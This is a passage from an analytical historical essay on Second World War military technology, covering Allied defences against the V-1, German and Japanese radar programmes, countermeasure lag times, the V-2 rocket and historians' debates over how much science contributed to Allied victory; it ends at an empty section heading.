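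The V-1 was hard to hit even though it flew straight, as gun predictors assumed a target would, and could not dodge. It crossed the coast at about 340 miles an hour and at only 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for light guns and awkwardly low for heavy ones. Crews who turned their guns by hand could not keep up with it, because from 3,000 yards it moved through about three degrees a second, nearly four times as fast as a bomber overhead at 20,000 feet and 200 miles an hour.

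Three American devices removed most of the manual work. The SCR-584 radar locked onto the bomb and followed it, and the Bell predictor turned the radar's readings into a continuous aim for guns moved by electric motors. The proximity fuze did not need to be set to a time. General Pile's report in The Gazette states that automatic following first went into action in this battle, but that is true only for the defence of Britain, because the SCR-584 had already been used in action at Anzio. Britain's own electrically driven heavy guns needed concrete foundations, so Army engineers designed a steel platform, the "Pile mattress", that crews could lay much faster. By mid-August, 379 such guns were in place.

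Much of this equipment began to arrive only at the end of June, and the guns were in the wrong place to benefit from it. Hill and Pile had put them in folds of the North Downs, south of London, to shield their radars from German jamming. Allied bombers had destroyed most of the jamming stations before D-Day, so the guns were losing accuracy to guard against a threat that no longer existed. The gunners also could not use proximity fuzes inland, because a shell that missed might come down live on a village.

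Hill had asked Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler to write an explanation of new rules for pilots, but on 13 July Ambler argued for moving every gun to the coast. Watson-Watt had reached the same conclusion separately. On the coast the radars would pick up less clutter from the ground, the gunners could use the new fuze, and most of the bombs they hit would fall into the sea. But the guns would cut the fighters' area in two, and fighters had brought down 883 of the 1,192 bombs destroyed so far. Hill decided on the move that afternoon without asking the Air Ministry, which reprimanded him. When his superior suggested trying the idea on one stretch of coast, Hill replied that half-measures would be worse than useless. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July.

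The official totals in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive* divide the campaign at the move. The fractions come from shared kills.

| | 12 June–15 July | 16 July–5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs observed by the defences | 2,934 | 3,791 |
| Destroyed by guns | 261⅓ (9%) | 1,198½ (32%) |
| Destroyed by fighters | 924½ (32%) | 847 (22%) |
| Destroyed by balloons | 55⅓ (2%) | 176½ (5%) |
| Reached London | 1,270 (43%) | 1,070 (28%) |

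If the guns had kept destroying 9 per cent, they would have destroyed about 340 bombs in the second period, some 860 fewer than they did. The fighters, at their old rate, would have destroyed about 350 more than they did, so the guns gained much more than the fighters lost.

The improvement took weeks. In the first six days 204 of 473 bombs still reached London, a worse result than in the last week of the old arrangement. Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of countermeasures, gave weekly results for the guns in *Flying Bomb Attacks*, a newspaper report of October 1944. The guns shot down 17 per cent of the bombs entering their belt in their first week on the coast, 60 per cent by 23 August and 74 per cent in the last week. These percentages are higher than those in the table because they leave out bombs that never came within reach of the guns. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached. Guns destroyed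 65, fighters and balloons destroyed 25, and four reached London.

The move, the fuze, the radar, the electric guns, the addition of more guns, and the crews' new freedom to train whenever they were not firing all overlapped in those weeks. Because Hill refused a trial, nobody can separate their effects. Over the whole campaign, fighters destroyed nearly as many bombs as guns did, and the main attack ended because Allied armies overran the launching sites. Both facts weaken the claim, repeated by Carnegie Science, that the fuze saved London.

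The defences improved in two months because almost everything they needed already existed. Work on it had begun in 1940 to counter piloted bombers. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *London's Defence* (1945), Pile said in July 1945 that London had been lucky the attacks had not come six months sooner, when the equipment was not even in production. He exaggerated, since factories had been making the SCR-584 since May 1943, but hardly any had reached England. Sandys credited Allied bombing of the launching sites with the delay, but German technical troubles would probably have caused all but a few weeks of it anyway.

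Some of the improvement needed no new devices. Pilots and gunners had been blaming each other for stray shells and spoiled shots. Hill, who knew the pilots' difficulties from flying against the bombs, told station commanders to take their shell fragments to the nearest battery and talk to the gunners. The complaints soon faded. At night pilots could see a V-1's flame for miles but could not tell when they were within 300 yards, close enough to hit it but far enough away to survive its explosion. Elaborate radio devices failed to solve this problem, and the physicist Thomas Merton then produced a range-finder that cost little more than a shilling.

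The Allies had no such defence against the V-2 rocket, which began to fall in September. It reached England in under five minutes, at several times the speed of any aircraft. Pile wanted to fire a curtain of shells into its path. In March 1945 a panel of scientists estimated that 400 rounds would give at best one chance in thirty of hitting a rocket, or 12,000 rounds for each one destroyed, all of them bursting over London. By the time the Chiefs of Staff refused, the last rocket had already landed.

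### Scientists in the field

New equipment worked badly at first, and the people who could fix it were usually thousands of miles from the people who had noticed the faults. The Rad Lab's British branch, beside TRE at Malvern, brought them closer together. Its staff maintained the hand-built sets, trained crews and modified equipment in their own workshop instead of sending a complaint up through the Army and waiting for a redesign. They could also tell the main laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, directly which faults mattered. Terman's laboratory kept a similar group at Malvern for jammers, close to the airfields where they were used.

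Section T sent people as far as the South Pacific. James Van Allen, a young physicist who later discovered the radiation belts around the earth, took proximity fuzes there as a naval officer. He found that the early fuzes' dry batteries went flat within months in the tropical heat, so a ship might be firing shells whose fuzes could not work. He arranged for depots there to fit new batteries. Gunners could not have diagnosed the fault because the Navy did not let them know what was inside the fuze.

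Bomber Command's scientists helped the Eighth Air Force establish an analysis section, which applied Butt's method to American raids, plotting from photographs where the bombs had fallen. Its recommendations included having every aircraft in a formation release when the leader did. The share of bombs within 1,000 feet of the aiming point rose from under 15 per cent to over 60 per cent in about two years. Crews were also gaining experience and meeting fewer German fighters, so the analysts' advice does not explain the whole rise.

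Bush was slow to organize this kind of work. He had held that the OSRD should develop weapons and leave advice on their use to the services. In October 1943 he changed course and created the Office of Field Service under Karl Compton, four years after Fighter Command had put Larnder's section in its headquarters. When a commander asked for help, the office found a suitable scientist and sent him to work under that commander's orders. Most went to the Pacific, where distance made feedback slowest.

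## German and Japanese research compared

The Allied innovation cycle was an advantage only if it was faster than the enemy's, and parts of it were slow. The SCR-584 took 39 months to reach combat, and Bush had no organized way of sending analysts to field commanders until October 1943. Germany is harder to compare than Japan because it entered the war with some of the best radar in the world and ended it with weapons no Allied country had.

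### Germany's lead in radar

Rudolf Kühnhold, of the German navy's signals research division, tried to detect ships with 13.5 cm waves in 1933, seven years before the British magnetron. His transmitter was too weak, so he and a new firm, GEMA, moved to longer waves, at which engineers could generate enough power. In April 1936 the navy decided to fit its cruisers and battleships with GEMA's Seetakt, the first operational naval radar, which could detect a large warship at 15 to 20 km. GEMA also built Freya, an early-warning radar for aircraft. In December 1939 its crews alerted German fighters in time to shoot down about half of a force of 24 British bombers near Wilhelmshaven.

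German firms could also work quickly. Early in 1941 the night-fighter commander, Josef Kammhuber, asked the radio manufacturer Telefunken for a radar that a fighter could carry. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, a prototype was flying by the summer and the first Lichtenstein sets were in service in February 1942, about a year after the request. The American torpedo Fido, a fast project by Allied standards, took seventeen months. Telefunken's Wilhelm Runge had wanted to use a wavelength of 20 cm, but he was told that there was no time to experiment and that he should rely on the firm's experience at 50 cm. The set entered service sooner as a result, but the work brought Germany no closer to centimetric radar.

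In January 1939 the German government ordered radar researchers to concentrate on longer waves. Technical staff were scarce, and nobody had a tube that gave enough power at a few centimetres. The decision was defensible, since Britain's Chain Home radar worked on waves of ten metres or more, but Germany's mistake was not reconsidering it. The study attributes this to complacency. German officials were confident of their lead, while the British assumed that German scientists were exploring everything British scientists were.

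Rivalry between the services did more obvious harm. The German navy kept its Freya radar secret from the Luftwaffe until a demonstration to Hitler and Göring in July 1938. When Göring complained, the navy told him that the Luftwaffe could invent its own radar. The Luftwaffe bought Freya anyway, and the navy spent the rest of the war trying to spoil the Luftwaffe's relations with GEMA. The Luftwaffe also used its radars poorly. It connected them to its ground observers' telephone network, which was too slow, and left each air district to defend its own targets. Germany had no equivalent of the filter room at Stanmore, so controllers sometimes sent up a second group of fighters to chase the first. The Luftwaffe did not put warning, guns and fighters under one headquarters until February 1944.

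### The case for German failure

After 1945 many German scientists and officials blamed the regime for losing the scientific war. They said that the science minister had been weak and that many offices had duplicated each other's work. They also said that the armed services and large firms had hoarded staff and kept their results to themselves, and that the officers in charge had not understood technical matters. In their view, good ideas came too late because nobody was in overall control.

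In 1940 Germany's leaders expected to win soon and told the services to set aside projects that could not reach the front within about a year. The army drafted scientists freely, and late in 1943 the high command agreed to release about 5,000 of them. American draft boards wanted the Rad Lab's physicists too, but Bush could appeal to the president's office on their behalf, which no German scientist could do with Germany's leaders.

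The account also suited the people who gave it. In *„Wehrhaftmachung“ und „Kriegswichtigkeit“*, Maier (2002) examines whether German research labelled "important to the war" deserved the label, and traces the account to men such as Erich Schneider, a general in the army's ordnance office, and Walter Georgii, who had directed research for the Luftwaffe. Many scientists claimed that they had put the label on ordinary basic research to get money and keep colleagues out of the army. If that was so, they had fooled the Nazis and bore no responsibility for the weapons.

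Maier tested the claim by examining the projects themselves, rather than their label, at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Metals Research in Stuttgart, part of Germany's main network of research institutes. The institute had developed substitute alloys for the aircraft industry, which was short of metals, and had worked on mine detectors, torpedoes for the navy and the Luftwaffe, and proximity fuzes for attacking tanks from the air. After the war, France hired some of its staff for naval and air force laboratories. Maier concludes that the Nazi science administration, which historians often call incompetent, knew early on how to use this institute.

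One institute cannot represent a whole country, and the Allies' hunt for German scientists shows what the Allies expected to gain later, not how much the scientists had helped Germany during the war. But Flachowsky (2005) supports Maier, arguing that the plenipotentiary the government appointed to coordinate radar research did get departments to exchange results and solve urgent problems together.

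German weapons are the strongest evidence for the revised view that German research did not simply fail. Messerschmitt's jet fighter reached combat in the summer of 1944, at about the same time as Britain's, and was much faster. Gerhard Schrader, an IG Farben chemist looking for insecticides, discovered the first nerve agent, tabun, in 1936, and a German factory made thousands of tons of it during the war. The Allies had nothing like it and did not know it existed until 1945.

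In *Laying the foundation for wartime research* (2005), a survey of Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union, Maier, the historian Walter Grunden and their colleagues call the idea of German failure too simplistic. They still describe the German and Japanese systems as decentralized, as the older account does. The historians therefore disagree less about how Germany organized research than about how to judge it. Maier's group wants to assess each country on its own terms instead of against the American model. Maier also objects to measuring a project's importance only by its effect in battle, because the people who chose it could not know how the war would go.

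That is fair to the people concerned, but it does not show whether the Allies had an advantage in producing innovations. To count towards such an advantage, a device has to reach the front in time to affect the war. Germany never used tabun, partly because its leaders suspected that the Allies had nerve agents of their own, and its jet fighters arrived when the Luftwaffe was short of fuel and trained pilots. The older account is also weak on this question, because the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, which broadly supports it, draws its lessons from radar and the atomic bomb, the two fields in which the Allies did best. A study of rockets or nerve agents would have made German research look better organized.

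### The set from Rotterdam

On the night of 2 February 1943, a British Stirling bomber carrying an H2S radar crashed near Rotterdam during the RAF's second raid with the device. The radar's 10 cm magnetron survived. The Germans called the set the Rotterdam apparatus and formed a committee of the same name, which first met on 22 February under Leo Brandt of Telefunken. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) follows the minutes of the committee's meetings until they ended in September 1944.

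The committee decided to copy the British set exactly before designing its own. Bauer defends this as the quickest method because engineers already knew that the design worked and could use British parts in a German copy. By the second meeting, on 17 March, Telefunken had made and tested a copy of the magnetron. The first complete copy of the radar was nearly ready on 1 June, and by late June the Germans had put one on a concrete anti-aircraft tower in Berlin and tried it in the air. An engineer suggested taking a British prisoner on a test flight to ask whether the picture was as good as the original's.

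Some Germans were less impressed than the Allies expected. Bernard Lovell, who had led the development of H2S, described one of them in an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed memoirs. Over dinner, a German radio astronomer named Hackenberg told Lovell that he had collected the pieces of the bomber as a young man at Telefunken. When Lovell asked whether they had surprised him, Hackenberg said, "Not particularly." The remark comes from a dinner conversation decades ago, but the committee's speed suggests that Telefunken's engineers understood what they had.

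German factories were much slower than the laboratories. Telefunken and Sanitas, a maker of X-ray equipment, together produced about six magnetrons a week in June 1943. Bell Laboratories had made 30 in the month it received its British sample, before the United States entered the war. By July Sanitas alone was making ten a week, but bombs destroyed its works around the beginning of September. Telefunken took over production but made no more than five a month, enough for five radar sets with no spares.

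The rest of the programme was short of nearly everything else:

- In October 1943 researchers had only two generators for measuring how sensitive a receiver was.
- Good magnets were so scarce that some copies used the ones from crashed British aircraft.
- Making a single experimental tube could hold up a factory's production line for a day.

In the spring of 1944, Field Marshal Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, transferred 150 engineers to industry to work on 3 cm radar during the week and attend lectures on it at weekends.

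The German version, called Berlin, took up half the space of H2S and weighed 60 per cent less. By about July 1944, some 17 months after the crash, factories had delivered 35 sets. The Royal Navy had its first 10 cm sets at sea in the spring of 1941, roughly 14 months after the first magnetron ran in Birmingham. German engineers therefore worked at about the same pace as the British had, even though the Germans had a finished radar to copy. The larger difference was that Germany started three years later than Britain.

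The Germans were also quick to copy an American-built 3 cm radar that later fell near the Dutch village of Meddo. Bauer guesses that it fell in 1943, but *R-78/APS 15A* (2014), a web page on the set, gives 4 February 1944, which fits better because the committee was discussing the radar three weeks later. By the end of July the committee had a laboratory design for a 3 cm magnetron of 10 kilowatts.

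Bauer, who heads a foundation that studies German radio equipment, estimates from the serial numbers of surviving sets that Germany built about 500 Berlin radars, with perhaps 100 in use when the war ended. His totals are rough, and he is keen to correct the view that German engineers were out of their depth. But British analysts also thought in 1945 that Germany was closing the technical gap, and that its centimetric radars would have been very hard to counter after another year of war.

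### When Germany moved first

The U-boat and bomber campaigns mostly show how long Germany took to answer Allied devices. The Allies also had to answer several German ones.

The first was the magnetic mine, which German ships and submarines began laying in British waters in September 1939. It lay on the seabed and fired when a passing steel ship distorted the earth's magnetic field enough to tilt a needle inside it. Ordinary minesweepers cut the cables of floating mines, so they were useless against it. Britain had laid magnetic mines in 1918 but had no way to sweep them. On 23 November a naval team under John Ouvry took apart a mine that an aircraft had dropped on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. From this the Admiralty's scientists learned the strength and direction of the field that set it off. They fitted ships with a coil of cable whose current cancelled the ship's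 magnetism, and by March 1940 pairs of sweepers were towing cables that sent pulses of current through the water and exploded the mines from a safe distance.

The next German devices were radio beams that guided bombers at night. In the simplest, Knickebein, a pilot heard dots on one side of the beam, dashes on the other and a steady tone in the middle. A second beam crossed the first near the target. The bombers picked up the signals on a receiver they already carried for landing in bad weather, so British engineers who examined crashed aircraft saw nothing unusual. R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, worked out from prisoners' remarks and decoded messages that the beams must exist, and on 21 June 1940 an RAF aircraft found them. By September British transmitters were adding false dashes, which made the steady tone hard to find.

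From August, an elite German squadron used a more accurate system, X-Gerät. Britain built jammers for this too, but when the squadron led the raid on Coventry on 14 November, the jammers transmitted a tone of 1,500 cycles a second, and the German receivers accepted only signals near 2,000. Engineers corrected the tone within days. Jones's section knew about a third system, Y-Gerät, before German bombers relied on it, and Britain was jamming it almost as soon as they began to.

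In September 1943 U-boats began to use a torpedo that steered towards the noise of an escort's propellers. A few boats had carried a slower version that spring. The Allies had expected such a weapon, partly because they had one themselves, and within weeks escorts were towing noisy metal bars that drew the torpedoes away, though the noise also interfered with the escorts' own search for U-boats. The German navy had little reliable information about how well the torpedo worked, because crews had orders to dive deep after firing so that it would not turn on them, and they counted the explosions they heard as hits. They claimed about twelve escorts in the first convoy battle, when the real number was three.

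The Allies took longest to counter glide bombs. The Henschel 293 had wings, a small rocket motor and a flare in its tail, which a man in the bomber watched while he steered the bomb by radio. On 27 August 1943 it sank the British sloop Egret, and on 9 September another type of guided bomb sank the Italian battleship Roma. The first Allied jammers were based on guesses about the radio link and had little effect. Better ones appeared off Anzio early in 1944, and by the Normandy landings many ships carried effective jammers. Fighters were probably more useful than jammers, since the bomber had to fly slowly and steadily while it guided the bomb.

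The table counts from a device's first use to the first answer that worked. The dates are accurate at best to the month.

| German device | First use | Allied answer | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mine | September 1939 | Electric sweep, March 1940 | 6 months |
| Knickebein | June 1940 | Jammers, September 1940 | 3 months |
| X-Gerät | August 1940 | Corrected jammers, November 1940 | 3 months |
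| Henschel 293 | August 1943 | Useful jammers, January 1944 | 5 months |
| Acoustic torpedo | September 1943 | Towed noisemakers, October 1943 | 1 month |
| V-1 | June 1944 | Guns on the coast with new equipment, August 1944 | 2 months |
| V-2 | September 1944 | None by March 1945 | No answer |

For the six devices that the Allies answered, the median response time was three months. The median rises to four if it includes the five months between Metox and the Allies' 10 cm radar and the nine months they needed to learn how to jam the SN-2 night-fighter radar. Germany first answered Gee after five months, the Leigh Light with 1.5 m radar after three, 10 cm radar in the Bay of Biscay after eight and Window after three, which also gives a median of four.

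Twelve cases are too few to settle the question, and the result depends on which cases are included. Adding Oboe, which Germany needed well over half a year to jam, would lengthen the German response time. Even so, the twelve cases give little support to the idea that Allied laboratories countered new devices much faster than German ones.

The Allies had a clearer lead in the number of devices they introduced. The Office of the Secretary of Defense study describes the Luftwaffe's radar work from 1942 on as a series of reactions to Allied moves. A side that keeps introducing new devices can repeatedly put its opponent behind, even if the opponent catches up quickly each time. The German responses also tended to arrive in small numbers at first because the factories making them were already overloaded.

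### The V-2 rocket

The Allies never found a way to counter the V-2 during the roughly 200 days it was in use. Allied aircraft tried to jam its radio control, but most of the rockets were not radio-controlled. Attacks on England ended when advancing Allied armies cut off the launching areas in the Netherlands.

The V-2 shows that a long response lag is not enough to make a weapon valuable. Germany launched about 3,200 of them, each with a warhead of about a ton, for an average of 16 tons a day. On 12 March 1945, Bomber Command dropped more than 4,800 tons on Dortmund in one afternoon, about 50% more than all the V-2s carried. The rockets killed some 2,700 people in Britain and about 5,000 in all. Historians estimate that at least 10,000 prisoners died making the rockets or building the factory.

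Historians usually put the cost of the German army's rocket programme at about 2 billion marks, or roughly half a billion dollars at the time. Germany therefore spent about as much on one weapon as the OSRD spent on more than two thousand research contracts, which was $536 million in all. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the German one includes factories and the OSRD's mostly does not. The Manhattan Project, which also built factories, cost $2.2 billion, but the American economy was more than three times as large as Germany's, so the two countries spent similar shares of their economies on the bomb and the rocket.

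The programme also took engineers and materials that Germany needed elsewhere, and some historians see this as its main effect on the war. Maier warns against judging the programme only by hindsight, citing the historian Gerhard Weinberg's finding that German leaders were counting on the V-weapons to decide the war. They were right that the technology had a future. But a rocket that could not hit a target smaller than a city needed a far more powerful warhead, and Germany had no serious programme to build one. The study contrasts Roosevelt's steady support for the atomic bomb with Hitler's dismissal of the German effort, although German chemists had been the first to split uranium.

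The V-2 also came out of well-organized research. Its developers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, had money, central direction and people from many disciplines, and historians compare the center with the Manhattan Project. Better organization would not have helped Germany if it had led to the same choice of project.

### Japan

Japanese scientists made two important advances in radar before the war. In 1926 Hidetsugu Yagi and a colleague invented the directional antenna that is still common on rooftops. By 1939 the Japan Radio Company, working with the navy, had a 10 cm cavity magnetron that gave about 500 watts continuously, some months before Randall and Boot ran theirs. That year the navy used a 10 cm set to detect ships up to five kilometres away in Tokyo Bay. Despite this early start, Japanese radar in 1945 was at the level Britain had reached in 1940 or the United States in 1942,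 according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense study, which relies heavily on Grunden's book on Japan's secret weapons.

The Japanese services gave radar little support until war broke out in Europe. The army's first set, Type A, sent out a continuous wave, so it could detect an aircraft but not locate it, as in the Daventry trial. By 1941 the army had 120 of these sets along the Sea of Japan. The army changed to pulses only after a mission that left for Germany in December 1940 reported that the British used them.

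The Japanese navy thought that a radar's transmissions would give its ships away. It changed its mind after the Battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941, when British ships found an Italian squadron at night and destroyed most of it within minutes. Japanese officers credited the victory entirely to radar because they did not know that the British had read Italian messages. In August the navy ministry ordered a crash radar programme, but it came too late for the attack on Pearl Harbor, when the fleet had no search, gunnery or airborne radar. None of the Japanese carriers at Midway in June 1942 had radar, and lookouts saw the American dive bombers only when they were nearly overhead.

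Grunden and the study both put rivalry between the services first among the causes. The army and navy ran separate radar programmes, and firms had to keep a separate section for each and get permission to pass information between them. The army began to coordinate its own research in June 1943 and the navy in early 1945. Each laboratory and factory worked on one component and often knew little about the others. Officers did not tell civilian engineers how sets performed in battle, and barred civilian scientists from warships that carried them. Civilian researchers therefore lacked the feedback that the Rad Lab got by sending its people out with the equipment.

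Japan also had too few people and parts. By one estimate it had only 5 to 10 per cent of the research staff that the United States found necessary for a full radar programme. Even if the army and navy had duplicated all of each other's work, merging their programmes would at most have doubled the effective staff, to 10 to 20 per cent of the American requirement. Good vacuum tubes were scarce, and by the end of 1944 bombing had destroyed or forced out about 80 per cent of the capacity to make microwave equipment.

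Most of Grunden's evidence comes from reports by American intelligence officers, who interviewed Japanese engineers soon after the surrender. Both the officers and the engineers had reason to look for failures. Some historians say that Japan neglected radar because its officers preferred attack to defence, which is plausible but hard to prove.

Some Japanese successes do not fit this picture well. In early July 1943, in the Kula Gulf in the Solomon Islands, the destroyer Niizuki used its radar to find an American force before the Americans noticed it. The Japanese ships fired torpedoes from long range and turned away. They sank an American destroyer, whose commander thought a submarine was responsible. A year and a half after entering the war, the American navy still did not understand how far Japanese torpedoes could run. The next night, torpedoes from the same group of ships sank the cruiser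 Helena, whose gunners were the first to use the proximity fuze in combat. The Americans sank the Niizuki, the only Japanese ship there with radar.

### Organization, resources and allies

These cases make it possible to separate three explanations for why Germany and Japan fell behind.

Poor organization best explains why Germany started late on centimetric radar. Resources were not yet the problem, since Germany had the money for rockets and the physicists to begin microwave research in 1933. After the decision of 1939, and because of the services' secrecy, nobody with authority reconsidered the question. The Rotterdam committee suggests that Germans could organize research. Once formed, it brought together rival firms, the services and the universities, as the NDRC's divisions did, and it had a copy of the magnetron within six weeks.

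The committee could not make enough of them. After the summer of 1943, shortages of factories, tubes and engineers explain more of Germany's delay than its organization does. Japan had these shortages throughout the war. Germany's shortages were partly a choice, because it spent half a billion dollars on the V-2 rocket.

The third explanation is access to an ally's discoveries. The United States got the high-power magnetron from Britain through the Tizard Mission. Germany got one from a crashed aircraft more than two years after Bell Laboratories received the British sample. Germany and the territories under its control had also driven out Jewish scientists. Two of these refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated in Birmingham in early 1940 that an atomic bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235.

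Germany's help to Japan was not enough on its own. Germany gave Japan little because it feared that the Allies would capture whatever it sent. Even after it handed over complete plans for the Würzburg radar, Japan had built only three sets by the end of the war, one of which was in operation on trial.

The Axis had one chance at an exchange like the Tizard Mission, when the Japanese navy sent a mission to Germany in January 1941, about four months after Bowen and Cockcroft had shown the magnetron in Washington. Japan had a 10 cm tube, and Germany had years of experience building pulse radar. The visitors inspected German sets and took technical reports home, but the mission led to no joint centimetric radar.

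## Judgements since 1945 on how much science mattered

The Allies had larger economies than Germany and Japan as well as more effective research, so their victory alone does not show how much the research contributed. The first judgements came from the people who had run the research, several of whom were also arguing about how governments should pay for science in peacetime.

### The participants

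Bush made the strongest claim for science. In his January 1946 foreword to James Phinney Baxter's official history of the OSRD, he wrote that scientists, engineers, industrialists and officers had formed a partnership that created weapons "on a scale which determined the outcome." He gave examples in a second foreword, written for the paperback edition, Baxter (1968), *Scientists Against Time*. He wrote that the proximity fuze had ended the V-1 attack on London, and that the Germans accomplished little because their research groups hated one another more than they hated the enemy.

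Bush overstated both points. The main V-1 attack stopped when Allied armies captured the launching sites, and the Rotterdam committee got rival German firms and services to work together. He called the OSRD's independence from the military its "essential element", but admitted that British civilian research depended heavily on money from military channels and still produced results that Americans respected. The Birmingham physicists who built the magnetron were working for the Admiralty.

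Conant made a narrower claim, quoted in *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), that wartime research had to rely on "the basic knowledge at hand". If he was right, the Allies did not win by knowing more physics, because German physicists had read the same journals before the war.

Blackett thought science mattered mainly by changing how commanders used their forces. He said scientists had influenced the 1943 campaign against the U-boats more closely than any earlier British campaign. In 1960 he wrote that the war could have ended six months or even a year sooner if the Allies had used their aircraft more intelligently, with more of them over the Atlantic and fewer over German cities. He had argued for this in 1942 and lost, and he never published a calculation to support the estimate.

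Some wartime claims were hardly meant as estimates. Time reported that the physicist Arthur Compton thought 100 trained physicists might be worth more than a million infantrymen, and that some 1,500 American physicists were already working on defence. At that rate they would have been worth more than 15 million infantrymen, which is more people than the US armed forces had at their peak. An official American report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy claimed that American radar had been better than the enemy's throughout the war, which was as exaggerated as DuBridge's similar claim.

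The German naval commander Karl Dönitz wrote an essay, *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, while a prisoner in 1945, and the US Navy published it the next year (Doenitz 1946). He said that Germany had understood the importance of short waves for finding targets but had never caught up with its enemies, which he called a "decisive disadvantage". The Navy's introduction reports that he also thought the lack of a naval air arm was decisive.

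Dönitz also blamed a shortage of U-boats. Germany had about 48 of the main types when the war began and was building two to four a month. He expected those ordered in September 1939 to take about 21 months to build. By his figures, each U-boat sank only about a tenth as much tonnage per day in 1942 as in 1940. Most of that decline came before any aircraft carried 10 cm radar, although some escort ships already had it. Convoys, more escorts and evasive routing must therefore explain much of the decline.

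Neither Dönitz nor the public knew in 1946 that the Allies had been reading German naval messages. Britain kept this secret until the 1970s, so earlier histories credited radar with some of what codebreakers had achieved. The effects of radar and codebreaking are still hard to separate. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of the Atlantic Volume 3 Technical Intelligence from Allied Communications Intelligence*, Allied shipping losses stayed high in late 1942 while the Metox receiver was defeating Allied radar. But for most of 1942 Allied codebreakers also could not read the cipher that U-boats used in the Atlantic. They broke it again in December, about two months before 10 cm radar reached the Bay of Biscay.

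The historian Daniel Kevles explained in 1977 why the wartime record mattered so much to Bush. Senator Kilgore wanted a peacetime research agency that would spread its money widely, keep patents in public hands and answer to politicians. Gross and Sampat (2023), drawing on Kevles in *America, Jump-Started*, add that Kilgore thought the OSRD's reliance on big firms and a few universities had slowed technical progress during the war. Bush wanted scientists to run the agency and fund the best researchers. Crediting the OSRD with winning the war therefore also supported his plan. Gross and Sampat (2020) write in their working-paper version that the public's belief that science had won the war helped launch a huge expansion of federal research funding. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, largely along Bush's lines but with a small budget.

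### Production and resources

Many later historians focused on industrial production rather than science. In *Why the Allies Won* (1995), the British historian Richard Overy rejects the idea that greater resources made Allied victory certain. In early 1942 Germany controlled most of Europe's industry, and the outcome was still open. But he emphasizes how well each side turned its resources into weapons. In 1943 the Soviet Union made about 24,000 tanks from some 8 million tons of steel, while Germany made about 17,000 from 30 million tons. The Soviet advantage came from standard designs, long production runs and strict priorities, none of which required new science.

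Outnumbering an enemy also gives a larger advantage than the simple ratio of forces. In 1944 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain built about 163,000 aircraft, and Germany and Japan built about 68,000, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued during the First World War that when every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other, a side's fighting strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number. By this rule, each Axis aircraft would have had to be nearly six times as effective as an Allied one to make up the difference. The figure is only a rough guide, because the air fleets never met all at once, but few wartime inventions brought a sixfold improvement in anything.

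Overy's account has too many causes. He also credits leadership, morale, technology and the alliance itself, but gives no way to decide how much each mattered.

Phillips O'Brien, in *How the War Was Won* (2015), measures the war by the equipment each side made and lost. He finds that aircraft, ships and the weapons that fought them took well over half of German, Japanese, British and American production, while tanks took a small share. At Kursk in July 1943, in one of the largest tank battles of the war, Germany lost some 350 armoured vehicles in about ten days, a number its factories could replace within a few weeks. It lost far more equipment to bombing, blockade and fuel shortages, which kept factories from making weapons or destroyed the weapons before they reached the front. O'Brien concludes that Allied air and sea power won the war.

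Counting equipment leaves out soldiers, and about three-quarters of the German servicemen who died up to the end of 1944 died on the Eastern Front, where Allied air and sea power had only an indirect effect. O'Brien's argument also supports the case for science more than its emphasis on production suggests, because Allied aircraft and ships depended more than the armies did on radar, jamming, navigation aids and fuzes.

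David Edgerton doubts that the famous new devices were the ones that mattered most. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he points out that the German army used more horses in the Second World War than in the First. He also compares new weapons with what else the money could have bought, and estimates that the United States could have had about a third more tanks for the cost of the atomic bomb. He makes the same case against the V-2, which cost Germany a great deal and did little damage. In *Britain's War Machine* (2011), he argues that historians have paid too much attention to a few academic scientists, such as Tizard and Blackett. Government establishments and the design offices of private firms employed far more researchers and produced most of Britain's new weapons.

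Edgerton is right that expensive new devices were often poor value, but the V-2 shows that Germany chose the wrong project, which doesn't mean that all new devices did little. Radar fits his argument less well, because an aircraft without it had almost no way of finding a U-boat at night or in cloud. Spending the money on something else could not have bought much of a substitute.

### The people between the laboratory and the front

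Paul Kennedy's *Engineers of Victory* (2013) covers five problems that the Allies had to solve between early 1943 and the summer of 1944, including getting convoys across the Atlantic, winning control of the air over Germany and landing on a defended coast. Kennedy credits the engineers, middle-ranking officers and managers who turned ideas into working equipment and practice.

His best example is the Mustang, an American fighter whose original engine lost power at high altitude. In April 1942 Ronald Harker, a Rolls-Royce test pilot, flew one and suggested fitting his firm's Merlin engine, which kept its power much higher up. Both the aircraft and the engine already existed. Several officials resisted the idea, but others pushed it through, and Mustangs with Merlins began escorting American bombers in December 1943. With extra fuel tanks they could fly to Berlin and back, and within a few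 months the Luftwaffe had lost control of the air over Germany. Persuasion, redesign and production took up most of the roughly 20 months after Harker's flight.

Kennedy chose five problems that the Allies solved, which makes it hard to tell how much his problem-solvers mattered. Germany also had capable mid-level people, such as the engineers who put the first Lichtenstein radar into service in about a year. A fair test would compare them with their Allied counterparts, including those who failed. Kennedy also gives codebreaking little weight.

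Williamson Murray takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on learning. *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), which he edited with Allan Millett, compares how several countries developed armoured forces, air defence, carriers and other methods of warfare. In May 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, and many of them had thicker armour and better guns, but Germany had put radios in its tanks and trained their crews to work with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Britain's air defence is a similar case, since its radar was inferior to Germany's but its overall system was better.

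The idea that good armed forces adapt is hard to test, because historians usually decide who adapted well after they know who won. The German army was very good at learning from battle throughout the war and still lost. Murray explains this by separating success in battle from strategy, where German leaders made disastrous decisions. That is a fair answer, but it means that faster learning at the front could not make up for going to war with the Soviet Union and the United States in the same year.

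### Doubts about operational research

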